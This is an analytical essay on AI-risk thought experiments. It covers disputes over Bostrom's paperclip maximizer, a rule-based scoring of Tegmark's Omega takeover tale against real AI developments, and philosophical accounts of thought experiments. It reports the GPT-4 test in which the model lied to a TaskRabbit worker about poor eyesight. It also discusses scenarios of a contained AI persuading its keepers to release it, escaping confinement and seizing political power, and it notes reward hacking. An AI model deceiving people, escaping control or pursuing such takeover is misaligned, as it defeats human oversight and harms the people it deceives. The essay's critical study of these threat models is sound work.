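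So the argument over old essays was also about how surprised MIRI ought to be. Rob Bensinger, another member of MIRI, had said that he and Yudkowsky didn't predict such good language skills so early, and that this changed some of their views about AI. In 2010, when a commenter wrote that controlling the earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", Yudkowsky replied, "Well said." These remarks show that both men misjudged the order in which abilities would arrive. One of their defenders pointed out that the remarks aren't evidence that either man thought language was a major part of the alignment problem.

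Vojta Kovarik, who took MIRI's side on what the argument had been, thought that current models did care about people's preferences, but that powerful AI would have to care robustly, even under much more pressure to achieve a goal. He said that one thing that would change his mind was a language model that users couldn't trick into breaking its rules, even without extra filters on its inputs or outputs. This test is more helpful than the claim that GPT-4 doesn't really care. Another participant asked how anyone could know whether that claim was true, and what it would even mean for it to be true or false.

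A year later Barnett admitted that he had worded the post carelessly, and restated his point using paperclips. Around 2015, he said, people on LessWrong often imagined telling an AI in English to "make as many paperclips as you can" and watching it follow the order until it caused a catastrophe. Language models usually do what the user meant. He concluded that the old worry about AI rigidly following a badly specified goal was misguided when applied to these models.

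The popular paperclip story has done badly as a forecast about machines that take orders in English. That doesn't refute Bostrom's version, which is about a superintelligence whose final goal is to make paperclips. GPT-4 was neither superintelligent nor built around a goal like that. But Bostrom's argument needed the premise that people will write down a different goal from the one they have in mind, and Barnett's evidence makes that premise look weaker than it did in 2014. The premise may still hold, because developers trained GPT-4 partly to give answers that people rate highly. Such answers are usually good, but a much more capable system might find ways to get high ratings without being useful.

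### "The AI may indeed understand"

The dispute started again in November 2025, this time over one sentence in Bostrom's book. In *Varieties of Doom*, JDP lists ways he thinks events have discredited the worldview that Yudkowsky taught his readers. One item says that, contrary to Bostrom, AIs will probably understand what we mean by our goals before they are superintelligent. As evidence of Bostrom's mistake, JDP quotes Bostrom's reply to an imagined reader who objects that nobody wanted the AI to turn people into an endless recording of digital bliss. The AI "may indeed understand that this is not what we meant", Bostrom wrote, but its final goal is to make us happy.

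Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was baffled by JDP's use of the quotation. In the comments on *Varieties of Doom*, he pointed out that it contradicts the point JDP was using it to support, and asked whether JDP had misread it.

JDP replied that he was talking about when the AI understands happiness. On his reading, Bostrom's programmers have to put happiness into code before any AI understands the idea well enough to help them. By the time one does, it is too powerful for anyone to change its goal. If a weaker AI with a good grasp of happiness had been available, the programmers would have used it. Bostrom expects them to get the goal wrong by default, so JDP concludes that Bostrom must have expected no such AI to arrive in time.

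JDP also relied on other parts of the book, such as Bostrom's warning that a small error in defining pleasure, or in turning the definition into code, could be catastrophic. Language models already capture the meaning of such words in detail, long before anyone has built a superintelligence, and JDP counts this against Bostrom. He still expects simple attempts to train an AI on a language model's judgments to go badly, but he says the problem has gone from almost impossible to "merely tricky".

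Habryka's reading is simpler. Bostrom says the AI may understand, so he can't have been predicting that it wouldn't. Other commenters supported Habryka. One noted that Bostrom described the problem as one of loading values into a machine, never as one of understanding them. Another said that a computer hasn't misunderstood you when you make a mistake in a line of code. A third argued that an early AI with a good grasp of human values would contradict Bostrom only if people could use it to make an AI care about those values.

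Habryka is right about the sentence. Just before it, Bostrom supposes that the programmers have somehow given the AI the goal of making us happy. Things still go wrong, so the trouble in this example can't be that nobody could define "happy". MIRI's 2017 technical agenda, which Barnett quotes, cites the same chapter of Bostrom's book in arguing that an AI able to work out the intended goals must also be built to pursue them. So people close to the debate were reading the chapter Habryka's way well before GPT-4.

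JDP has a better case about the book as a whole. Bostrom did say it would be extremely difficult to get an idea like happiness into a machine's goal, and language models have made at least part of that job easier than he suggested. But he never wrote that no AI would understand happiness until it was too late. JDP needed thirteen steps to get from the book to that prediction, and several of them concern what Bostrom must have believed for his other remarks to make sense. After a still longer explanation, Habryka said he could at least see the shape of an argument. Bostrom's belief that the task was very hard isn't enough to treat the disputed sentence as a failed forecast.

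### Putting odds on the paperclip maximizer

JDP also gave the paperclip maximizer a probability, which few critics have tried to do. He accepts that such a machine is "theoretically and rigorously imaginable", since somebody could combine a powerful predictor with a powerful planning program and give the planner a stupid goal. He calls the idea of a vast space of possible minds an intuition pump for helping readers see that possibility. But he doubts that the first human-level AIs will be like that, partly because different neural networks trained on data about the same world seem to learn similar concepts.

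To get a number, he asked what AIs would be like if they replaced us, and estimated the chance that they would have each of six qualities that people value:

| Quality | JDP's estimate |
|---|---|
| They are conscious | 80% |
| There is more than one of them | 90% |
| They care about each other | 99% |
| They get bored | 90% |
| They avoid simply hacking their own rewards | 80% |
| They keep learning | 90% |

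Multiplying these gives about a 46% chance that they would have all six. To find the chance of a paperclip maximizer, JDP multiplied the chances that each quality would be missing: 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0000004, or one in 2.5 million. He thought this result was a little extreme. He had previously told people that he put the chance somewhere below 1%, and he advised readers to take his figures "seriously but not literally".

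Commenters on *Varieties of Doom* found several problems with the calculation. Multiplying the figures works only if the qualities are independent, but an AI that isn't conscious may well be less likely to care about others. A machine could also be conscious, curious and quick to learn and still want only paperclips. The most serious objection was that JDP had calculated the chance of losing all six qualities, when Yudkowsky had argued that losing any one essential quality could make the future almost worthless. If Yudkowsky is right, and all six are essential, the relevant figure is the chance that at least one is missing, which is 54% on JDP's own estimates.

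## The admirers' view that the Omega tale is coming true

In October 2023 Alan D. Thompson, an AI consultant who writes a newsletter called The Memo, put the Omega tale on his website. One button in *AGI achieved internally* (2023) replaces the Omegas with OpenAI and Prometheus with GPT-7, and another replaces them with Google DeepMind and Gemini 5. Between Tegmark's paragraphs, Thompson added notes about real events that resemble the plot.

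Thompson calls the two labs "very real" and the two models "future", and a reader who presses the OpenAI button and works through the notes could easily get the impression that the tale is coming true, though he never writes that. His notes make the tale look like a rather good forecast, whereas Robin Hanson thought it was a bad one.

### Seventeen notes and four cuts

In six of the seventeen notes, Thompson matches part of the plot to something that had happened by 2023. Two more match part of the plot to proposals, such as Mustafa Suleyman's idea of testing whether an AI can make $1 million. The rest point out differences, make jokes or link to background reading, some of it by Thompson.

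The note on Mechanical Turk says that OpenAI used a competitor, TaskRabbit, to test GPT-4, and cites a page of OpenAI's GPT-4 report. On that page, the model messages a TaskRabbit worker for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. When the worker asks whether it is a robot, the model replies that it has poor eyesight. The tale and the test both involve a deception, but the Omegas' plan depends on an AI doing paid work for people who take it for a person, while in the test the AI tried to hire a person, who did the work.

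Thompson cites an AI-made episode of *The Flintstones* and another of *South Park*, both from 2023, as parallels to the Omegas' first film. Both imitate shows that people had created, while Prometheus makes up a new story. As a parallel to the multilingual series, he cites a dubbing service that ElevenLabs launched in October 2023. It dubs voices, but in the tale the characters' mouth movements and hand gestures also change with the language.

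Thompson's parallel to Prometheus's research reports is weaker. Those reports describe new physical effects and manufacturing techniques. His example is a report by OpenAI's staff, who credited GPT-4 with formatting text, writing summaries and correcting the prose.

Thompson acknowledges some differences. Prometheus has no internet connection, but he notes that many models in 2023 already had web access. Prometheus is still fairly narrow on its first Sunday, but he says GPT-4 is general.

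In another note, Thompson says that Tegmark published the story "just before Google announced the Transformer". *Life 3.0* came out in late August 2017, and Google described the Transformer on its research blog within days, at the end of the month. Thompson is right if that post was the announcement, but wrong if the announcement was *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper on the Transformer that Google's researchers had posted in June.

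Twelve of the seventeen notes come before the end of the streaming site's first month. Only three come in the last two parts of the tale, where the Omegas gain political power. One is a joke about AI's critics, one is about Khan Academy using GPT-4 for tutoring, and one is about an essay on basic income by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

Thompson also made four cuts in those parts, apparently to keep his copy within fair use. He removed the switch from trusted news to persuasion, the videos that change people's politics, the failed resistance, the landslide elections and the list of seven slogans. His readers therefore learn that "Items 2–6 eroded state power" without seeing those items. Anyone who reads the tale only in this edition will see nearly all the parts that have real counterparts but few of the others.

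### Two more machines called Prometheus

By 2026 the people running AI companies were making grander claims than Thompson had. "We are now, like, in the singularity," Altman said on a podcast in July, quoted in Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). Elon Musk said much the same. The singularity is a popular name for the moment when machines start improving themselves faster than people can follow, which is roughly what happens to the Omegas on their first Friday. But neither man mentioned Tegmark in these remarks. Axios adds that AI can't yet build a series of better successors with little human guidance, and people still choose the research goals.

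Other resemblances are striking but weaker evidence, such as the real AI projects that share the name of the Omega Team's AI, Prometheus. Jeff Bezos has an AI company called Prometheus, which Axios' *Prometheus, Jeff Bezos' AI startup, is now worth $41 billion* (2026) reports is worth that much. The company declined to discuss a reported plan for an affiliate to raise $100 billion, buy old industrial firms and use their data at Prometheus. Meta gave the same name to its first planned AI supercomputer cluster, as The Blaze's *The price tag on Mark Zuckerberg's bid for superintelligence* reports. Prometheus stole fire from the gods in Greek myth, so anyone naming a powerful new machine might think of him without having read Tegmark.

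If somebody did take the name from *Life 3.0*, the match would be even weaker evidence of foresight, because the book would have caused it. Félix Pharand-Deschênes argues in *The Mythurgic Age* that fiction "trains, funds, names, directs, and accelerates" reality as well as predicting it.

One of the inventions in Tegmark's tale also partly matches a real drug. In the tale, a Boston company announces a trial of the first effective weight-loss drug without side effects. In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration approved semaglutide for weight loss. It works well but has side effects, and its developers had no AI like Prometheus.

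Hits like these are almost guaranteed when somebody looks for them afterwards. If a year brings 100 notable news stories about AI, and each has a 3% chance of resembling a given part of the tale by accident, the chance that at least one will resemble it is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. The searcher can also choose among tales, and if enough people write about the future of AI, some will seem to have predicted it. A commenter on eamag's post *Accelerando (2005)* (2026), which links to a novel by Charles Stross, wrote that the book "has prophecies that are coming true and it's scary". In the novel, a man runs his life through software agents in his glasses, and can barely function when he loses them.

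### Two rules for the score

Choosing the rule before marking the items limits this. Under a loose rule, an item in the tale is matched if people have done something similar with AI, at any speed and in any order. Semaglutide doesn't count, because nobody needed AI to make it. Under a strict rule, the same event must have happened, after the events that come before it in the tale, and must have taken no more than ten times as long as Tegmark gives it. An item is undecided if the known facts don't settle the mark. The marks are as of early December 2026, and some may change.

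### The first weekend

The tale begins with a company setting its AI to work on building better AI, and this has happened. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates how much of the company's research Claude was doing. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story on KSL, reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August and collaborated on more than 90%. This item passes even the strict rule because nothing comes before it in the plot.

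The 26% figure needs some care because Claude models assessed Claude's own contribution. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explains the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories. Claude then studied how people and AI did the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated each task on a six-level scale, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leads" is the second-highest level, where the AI does most of the work from a broad instruction while a person supervises. The share Claude leads was under 1% in February. Even if the model was generous, it rated no part of the work as fully autonomous.

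Prometheus needs no supervision and finishes its first redesign in an hour. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was already out on 4 September 2026, and the company introduced version 5.2 on 9 November, at least 66 days (nearly 1,600 hours) later. Version numbers are a crude measure because companies can assign them however they like, but the strict rule allows only ten hours.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides a better measure. Anthropic let METR, an independent group that studies what AI systems can do, look inside the company. AP (2026) summed up the result as Anthropic developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, what used to be a year's progress still takes about six months. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3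 times the earlier rate, with most of the increase probably due to AI.

This is the strict failure most likely to change soon. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. She may be right, but we can't infer from acceleration alone how fast progress will eventually be. AI certainly hasn't gone far beyond people in a weekend. Whether it has done so at all is, for now, undecided under the loose rule, since it is superhuman at many things and still needs people for others.

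Anthropic's secrecy partly matches the Omegas'. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. The Omegas also hide how good their AI is, but from everyone, while Anthropic publishes progress figures and invites outsiders in.

The Omegas also have no close rival. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, ranked Anthropic and OpenAI first and second, followed by Meta, SpaceXAI, Moonshot, Z.AI and Google. In another version of the ranking, the best Anthropic and OpenAI models tied on 53 points, and Meta's best scored 48. Some lab may have a far better model that it hasn't announced, but the race itself is public. The tale fails here under both rules, and the Omegas' profits depend on their monopoly.

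The parallel also fails on containment. The Omegas keep Prometheus offline in a locked room to make misbehaviour impossible, while Anthropic expects some misbehaviour and tries to catch it. By KSL's account, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August. It checks every action before an agent carries it out, and it blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000 out of more than a billion decisions in a month.

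Thompson does have a good match for Pandora's Box, the sealed virtual computer in which the Omegas run Prometheus's programs. He says GPT-4's data analysis tool also runs each new conversation in its own virtual machine. The match fails the strict rule only because the tool didn't follow a weekend of self-redesign. But it wasn't much of a prediction, because people could already buy virtual machines in 2017, and Tegmark explains in the tale that many Mac users did.

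### Half of Mechanical Turk

On its first night, Prometheus does about half the kinds of task on Mechanical Turk acceptably well. The nearest recent measure is the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

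That is about a sixteenfold rise in thirteen months. Freelance projects are usually harder than describing a web page or transcribing a recording, so an AI that can handle 41% of them can probably handle more than half of the task types on Mechanical Turk, which counts as a match under the loose rule.

This remains undecided under the strict rule because the index measures a different kind of work. It doesn't show when AI passed the halfway mark on Mechanical Turk, or whether a single new model accounted for most of that progress. Thirteen months is far too slow to match the tale, but AI may have progressed much faster on the easier tasks.

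Anthropic's revenue is growing far more slowly than the Omegas' money. Simon Willison (2026) cites Financial Times figures that put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $47 billion in May 2026 and $65 billion in July. At that rate, it would double in a little over four months. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* calls the labs' acceleration in 2026 "simply astonishing", which it is by normal standards, but the Omegas double their money every eight hours, almost 400 times as fast. Revenue also isn't the same as return on investment, since Anthropic has to pay for an enormous amount of computing out of it.

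### From the cartoons to the Alliance

After three months, the Omegas' streaming site takes in more than $100 million a day. Anthropic and OpenAI both earn more than that. Anthropic's revenue of $65 billion a year is about $178 million a day, and OpenAI's revenue of over $40 billion a year is roughly $110 million a day. Their revenue fits the story, but their business doesn't, because they sell AI models and the Omegas' site sells cartoons.

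AI-made entertainment has been much less successful with the public. The music service Deezer reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks get only 1–3% of streams, and in 2025 up to 85% of their streams were fraudulent. If that rate still held, genuine plays of AI-generated tracks might make up as little as 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams.

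An admirer could cite the uploads as evidence that the tale is coming true, but a critic could cite the streams against it. The uploads support the admirer under the loose rule but not under the strict one, because the Omegas won by making shows that people wanted to watch. Deezer also labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, while the Omegas tell everyone that human studios made their shows. The labels may explain some of the difference in popularity between the AI tracks and the Omegas' shows.

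Meta's Prometheus cluster counts as a match for the Omegas' data centres under the loose rule. It doesn't count under the strict rule, because Meta built it under its own name, while the Omegas' centres belong to shell companies that describe them as ordinary commercial facilities.

The Omegas' secret hardware and hidden political persuasion are undecided under both rules. If a company were doing either of these well, outsiders might not know. That possibility doesn't make either one likely, and an admirer can't count them as correct predictions just because nobody can rule them out.

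The rest of the takeover would be hard to miss. Robots haven't replaced most workers in farming, shops or construction. No new chain of free news channels has become the most trusted source around the world, no wave of parties has won landslides on the seven slogans, and governments still govern. Thompson's note on Altman's basic income essay doesn't fit this part of the tale well, because the campaign for basic income collapses once the Omegas' community projects take off.

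### The total

These are the marks in the order of the plot:

| In the tale | Nearest real counterpart | Loose rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company sets its AI to build better AI | Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research | Matched | Matched |
| The AI redesigns itself in hours | AI development about twice as fast as a year before | Matched | Not matched |
| The AI goes far beyond people | Superhuman at many things, but not all | Undecided | Not matched |
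| The team hides how good its AI is | Anthropic redacted evidence | Matched | Not matched |
| No rival is close and nobody suspects a race | Seven labs in a public ranking | Not matched | Not matched |
| The AI stays off the internet | Many models have web access | Not matched | Not matched |
| Its programs run in sealed boxes | Virtual machines for GPT-4's data analysis | Matched | Not matched |
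| It does half of Mechanical Turk's task types | 41.3% of freelance projects | Matched | Undecided |
| Money doubles every eight hours | Revenue on course to double in about four months | Matched | Not matched |
| It makes a moving cartoon film | AI-made episodes of existing shows | Matched | Not matched |
| Its series suit every major language | AI voice dubbing | Matched | Not matched |
| Its entertainment beats Netflix | Over half of Deezer's uploads on peak days | Matched | Not matched |
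| Shell companies build its data centres | Meta's openly named cluster | Matched | Not matched |
| It designs secret, superior hardware | Unknown | Undecided | Undecided |
| Its reports lead to inventions in almost every field | GPT-4 helped to edit its own report | Matched | Not matched |
| Robots replace most workers in many industries | None | Not matched | Not matched |
| Its news channels become the most trusted | None | Not matched | Not matched |
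| It teaches any subject to anyone | Khan Academy's tutoring with GPT-4 | Matched | Not matched |
| It quietly changes people's politics | Unknown | Undecided | Undecided |
| Parties with its slogans win landslides | None | Not matched | Not matched |
| Its companies take over from governments | None | Not matched | Not matched |

Under the loose rule, the Omega tale has twelve matches (57%), six failures and three undecided cases. Under the strict rule, it has one match (5%), seventeen failures and three undecided cases.

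Each total favors one side. The loose count includes several very weak matches, above all the one in which correcting a report's prose counts as discovering new physics. The strict rule is harsh because, once the AI fails to redesign itself in hours, every later event is out of order, so almost nothing after the first morning could pass.

The score also depends on how the story is divided into items. If the news channels, the persuasion, the elections and the takeover from governments count as one item instead of four, the loose score rises from 12 out of 21 to 12 out of 18, or 67%, though nothing in the world has changed. An admirer could raise it further by splitting the first weekend into more items.

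Wherever the lines are drawn, most of the loose matches come early in the story. Ten are among the first thirteen items, which cover roughly the first few months after the launch. Only two are among the last eight, in which the Omegas turn their money and technology into power. Those two are about inventions and online courses, and neither gives anyone control of a government.

Admirers can also argue that the events of the tale haven't begun. Tegmark counts time from the launch of Prometheus, and perhaps nobody has launched a Prometheus yet. If so, every strict failure becomes undecided, and the score would be one match, no failures and twenty undecided. This is a fair reading of a story without a date, but it would be just as fair in 2050, and it gives admirers no reason to think the tale is coming true now. Admirers who use this defence also can't count AI cartoons from 2023 as early hits,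 because those would have appeared before the launch.

Thompson has since tried a better method. *Alan's ASI indicators (first 50)* (2024), which he archived in November 2024, lists fifty signs of artificial superintelligence, each to be marked as achieved, partially achieved or not achieved. The first is that AI repeatedly improves its own hardware. Because he wrote the list in advance, readers can see the misses as well as the hits. "Partially achieved" still leaves him some room for interpretation, and he sets a lower bar than Bostrom did, since Thompson's superintelligence only has to match a human expert in practically any field.

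## What a thought experiment commits its author to

If Tegmark meant the Omega tale only as an illustration, none of those failed matches counts against him, but an illustration can still be wrong. Isaac Newton explained the moon's orbit by imagining a hilltop cannon that shoots its ball further and further, until the earth curves away as fast as the ball falls and the ball circles the earth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this as an example of a thought experiment that makes a known result easy to understand. Newton wasn't predicting that anybody would fire such a cannon, but his picture would be misleading if the moon stayed up for some other reason.

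"It was only an illustration" is a good answer to someone who complains that the events never happened, but not to someone who thinks the point they illustrate is false. To judge the paperclip story, readers first have to work out its point.

### Dennett's knobs

Daniel Dennett advises treating an intuition pump as a machine with many knobs and turning them to see whether your reaction changes. He took the idea from the AI researcher Douglas Hofstadter, according to Times Higher Education's *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking, by Daniel C. Dennett*. If your reaction stays the same when you change a detail, it didn't depend on that detail. *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping* describes this as a way to find the essential parts of a problem.

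In a Big Think video, Dennett tries it on a story by Greene and Cohen about free will. Evil scientists design a man, Mr. Puppet, to live a life of crime. He is as rational as anybody else, and he kills someone in a drug deal that goes wrong. Greene and Cohen expect readers to feel that he isn't responsible.

Dennett then changes the details that shouldn't matter. He replaces the scientists with an indifferent environment that happens to make crime likely. The killer becomes a Harvard graduate who embezzles millions at Lehman Brothers and pushes a witness off a balcony. Finally, Dennett renames him Captain Autonomy. After these changes, it is much harder to feel sure that he isn't responsible. Dennett claims to have shown only that supposedly irrelevant details made a huge difference, not that the man is responsible.

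His own version isn't neutral either, because the name "Captain Autonomy" biases readers as strongly in the opposite direction as "Mr. Puppet" did. Calling the man Mr. Smith would have been a fairer test.

### Norton's premises

The philosopher John Norton, in *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism*, argues that thought experiments are ordinary arguments in a vivid form. He says he has never found a scientific thought experiment that he couldn't rewrite as an argument, and he takes this as evidence for his view. He also thinks pure thought can only transform what people already know, so anything a thought experiment teaches about the world must come from its premises. A thought experiment can fail because a premise is false or because a step in the reasoning is bad.

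Dennett told Brockman that an intuition pump gets people to say "Aha!" but doesn't have a conclusion. If so, an author could mislead readers without asserting anything false. On Norton's view, however, an author whose story convinces people has given them an argument and is responsible for it.

*On Thought Experiments* (Norton, 2004) shows how readers can overlook a false premise in an imagined scene. In its example, a long rod cut from a metal plate glides at an angle towards the same-sized slot it left, with the two kept parallel. According to special relativity, moving objects shrink in the direction they travel. Seen from the plate, the rod is moving, so it is slightly shorter than the slot and slips through. But the slot is what moves and shrinks when seen from the rod, so the rod can't pass. These results can't both be true, so a reader might conclude that moving objects don't really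 shrink.

Norton writes the reasoning out line by line and finds that it wrongly assumes the two views differ only in that the rod and slot have swapped places. If the rod and slot are parallel as seen from the plate, they are tilted relative to each other as seen from the rod, and the tilt lets the rod through.

Norton also points out that some parts of a thought experiment can change freely. Newton's thought experiment about a spinning bucket of water, for example, works equally well with a wooden bucket or a leather one. If changing a part means the conclusion no longer follows, that part is an essential premise.

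Rachel Cooper rejects Norton's view and says that an argument and a thought experiment may reach the same conclusion in different ways. To see that a square peg won't go through a round hole of the same diameter, people picture the peg and the hole, and she doubts anyone can turn that picturing into premises. In her own view, a thinker shows that a case is possible by building a consistent model of it, which can involve pictures as well as premises.

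Cooper's standard may be the harder one for AI stories to meet. She warns that a thought experiment can fail because its author doesn't know the laws that govern the things in it. The philosopher Bernard Williams asked what would happen if people split like amoebas. Cooper wonders whether each half would have one leg, in which case it would fall over, or whether the person would first grow a second head. The case proves nothing because nobody can answer such questions. Similarly, nobody had observed a superintelligence when Bostrom and Tegmark wrote about one. Their reasoning about what follows from having a goal was better supported than their descriptions of how quickly such a machine could invent things.

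### The paperclip story as four premises

In Norton's form, the paperclip story looks like this:

1. A machine can be extremely intelligent and still have a goal as worthless as making paperclips.
2. The people who build it may give it such a goal, either by specifying the wrong one or by training it badly.
3. A machine with that goal will pursue it without limit.
4. The machine will be too powerful for anyone to stop.

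The conclusion is that a machine like this could turn the earth into paperclips and kill everyone.

The claim that intelligence and goals can vary independently is a claim about what is possible. To refute it, a critic would have to show that it is contradictory, perhaps by proving that any mind that understands the world well enough must come to care about the right things. Even a thousand examples of kind superintelligences wouldn't refute it, because they wouldn't show that an unkind one is impossible.

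A rival story wouldn't refute the paperclip maximizer. Suppose somebody imagines a superintelligence that thinks hard about its goal, decides paperclips are pointless and takes up medicine. Both machines can be possible, and the stories conflict only if one author says that every superintelligence would keep its original goal and the other says that none would. Norton, by contrast, collects pairs of thought experiments with opposite results, so at least one in each pair must contain a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a counter thought experiment to a defence lawyer's alternative account of the evidence, which only has to raise a reasonable doubt. The medicine story raises some doubt that a superintelligence would keep its original goal, but gives no reason to doubt that this is possible.

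It is also hard to deny that builders may give a system goals they did not intend, because people make mistakes. A warning needs the stronger factual claim that builders are fairly likely to make this mistake. Evidence can count against that claim, such as a long run of increasingly capable systems that turn out to have the intended goals.

Bostrom suggested a partial remedy for badly worded requests in the same 2003 paper that introduced the paperclips. People wouldn't always need to define a goal in detail, because they could ask the superintelligence to work out what they meant. It could estimate how they would judge an outcome if they had better memories, more intelligence and a very long time to think about it. This only works if the superintelligence already has the goal of helping them, so Bostrom still thought the choice of its top goal was of the utmost importance.

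The builders' premise covers two mistakes, which is a problem for Norton's view that a thought experiment is an argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher Bishop objected to this view because people on opposite sides of a dispute can draw different arguments from the same thought experiment. If Norton is right, they must be discussing two different thought experiments and talking past each other. That describes the paperclip dispute rather well. Yudkowsky was talking about a machine that ends up with a goal nobody chose, while many of his readers were thinking of one that follows a bad order.

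The premise that the machine pursues its goal without limit applies only if the goal has no natural stopping point and the machine tries to achieve as much of it as it can. Such a machine would be evidence against the premise if it had plenty of resources and stopped on its own. A machine with many competing goals wouldn't test the premise.

Whether anyone could stop the machine depends partly on what other agents exist. Bostrom lists "superpowers", such as hacking and social manipulation, that would help an AI take control. *Superintelligence 8*, the notes from Katja Grace's reading group on the chapter containing that list, explains that he measures these powers against those of other nearby agents. A machine that could easily defeat every human government might be ordinary in a world with fifty others like it. In 2003 Bostrom wrote only that the first superintelligence would "quite possibly"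 be unrivalled. He also thought that a superintelligence confined to an isolated computer, able only to exchange text with its keepers, might persuade them to release it. As preliminary evidence he cited Yudkowsky's AI Box Experiment, in which Yudkowsky played the machine. The experiment is evidence about how well people resist persuasion by another person, so it doesn't test what a machine could do.

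Someone could accept each of the four premises separately and still reject the conclusion, because things that are possible separately may not be possible together. For example, a critic might doubt that a machine could be clever enough to outwit everyone and also be the result of such a clumsy mistake. By putting everything into one story, Bostrom invites readers to check that the parts fit together, which a list of separate possibilities wouldn't do. But even if they fit, the story can only show that the outcome could happen, because its premise is only that the builders may make the mistake.

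### Stamps, cures and a deadline

Dennett's method shows which details of the story matter. If the machine makes stamps instead of paperclips, nothing else changes. The same is true of another of Bostrom's examples, which *Superintelligence 12* lists as the "Riemann hypothesis catastrophe". In it, an AI turns most of the world's resources into equipment for working on a famous problem about prime numbers.

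The outcome changes if the machine's goal is cures instead of paperclips. Suppose a hospital builds a superintelligence to cure as many cases of illness as possible. The machine needs patients, so it has a reason to keep people alive, and it may infect them again each time they recover. People are not turned into raw material, but they live in a way none of them would choose. Human extinction is therefore a detail that depends on the goal, while people lose control of their future in both versions.

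The change also affects how plausible the builders' mistake seems. Readers can much more easily imagine a well-meaning hospital asking a superintelligence for endless cures than anyone telling it to make endless paperclips. The argument is the same in both versions, so some of the scorn for the original may be about the paperclips. But the hospital version might make the mistake seem more likely than it is.

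The danger in the paperclip maximizer story depends on the machine's goal of making as many paperclips as possible. If its goal were to make ten paperclips by midnight, and it had no interest in anything that happened afterwards, it would have little reason to build factories in space, and most of the danger would disappear. The danger also depends on the machine's intelligence, since a paperclip maximizer only as clever as a mouse would be a nuisance at worst.

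If the paperclip maximizer had Bostrom's other goal from 2003, serving humanity, it would be just as intelligent, persistent and hard to stop, but the result might be wonderful. Which of the two futures happens depends entirely on what the builders get right or wrong, and the paperclip story gives no evidence about how likely they are to get it wrong.

### The Omega tale with its details changed

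The Omega tale has more moving parts, and fewer of them are possibility claims:

| What the plot needs | Kind of claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI can become better than people at improving AI | Possibility | A reason why it must always stop short |
| Once it does, it goes far beyond people in days | Conditional | AI that does nearly all AI research but still improves slowly |
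| One team gets there well before the others, in secret | Factual | Rivals of similar strength, or leaks |
| A team with that lead can turn it into money and then political power | Conditional | Voters, courts or armies that successfully resist such a team |
| The AI stays under the team's control | Conditional | AI systems that escape similar confinement |

The Omega Team story assumes that Prometheus stays contained, but Tegmark himself thinks it would very probably escape. Readers can test the story's assumptions about speed, secrecy and the number of teams by changing each one.

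Suppose the progress in the Omega Team story's first weekend took thirty years instead. Ben Garfinkel asked Lempel and colleagues to imagine something similar, with AI learning more each year of the tasks on an official list of what people do for a living. By the time a single system can do everything a person can, there may be many other very capable systems, some of them far better than people at particular things. People would also have time to prepare. Garfinkel compares this to climate change, which people are handling badly, but much better than if they had woken up one day to a completely different climate. The Omegas might still win over thirty years, but everyone else would see it happening.

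Next, suppose the takeoff is fast but everyone knows about it. A government might seize Prometheus at once. If none did, the Omegas could still make a lot of money, because people would buy a battery that charges in a minute no matter who designed it. Publicity would hurt their news channels more. Viewers might trust a channel less if they knew a machine was choosing its stories to change how they voted.

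Finally, suppose there are five equally good teams. They compete for customers, and their news channels contradict one another. No team ends up running the world unless one pulls ahead or they agree to share power. How easily one could pull ahead depends on how fast AI improves. A week's lead could be decisive if AI goes from below human level to far above it in a weekend, but it would hardly matter if that took thirty years.

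Together, the three changes remove most of the plot but leave the conditional claim that if a few people control machines that do most valuable work and are better than anyone at persuasion, everyone else will depend on those few people's goodwill. In 2003 Bostrom had listed the risk that the creators of a superintelligence would build it to serve only a "select group of humans", which requires neither a secret weekend nor a single company. The conditional claim could still be wrong, and it would count against it if the citizens of some country kept real political power long after machines had taken over most of their work. Tegmark's question about whether readers would want a future like the Omegas' also survives, because it never depended on the plot.

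### What "possible" can pay for

It is easy to say that an outcome is possible, but policies take money and effort, so an author who calls for action seems obliged to estimate how likely the outcome is.

Bostrom did ask for action. He said in an interview, *Letter from Utopia*, that one aim of *Superintelligence* was to draw attention to what would happen if AI research achieved its original ambition. He said that arguably nothing people had ever done would matter more, and that it might bring "an existential risk that should be taken seriously". But we can't conclude that a possible risk should be taken seriously without some idea of how likely it is.

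The usual reply is that a small probability is enough when the stakes are so high. Goertzel summarizes Bostrom as reasoning that if there is even a 1% chance that human-level AI is coming soon, the risk deserves careful attention. That 1% applies only to the timing. In Goertzel's summary, Bostrom also assumes that human-level AI would very likely lead to superintelligence fairly soon, and that superintelligence would very likely turn out terribly unless people met some very particular conditions. If each of those steps also had only a 1% chance, the risk would be one in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01).

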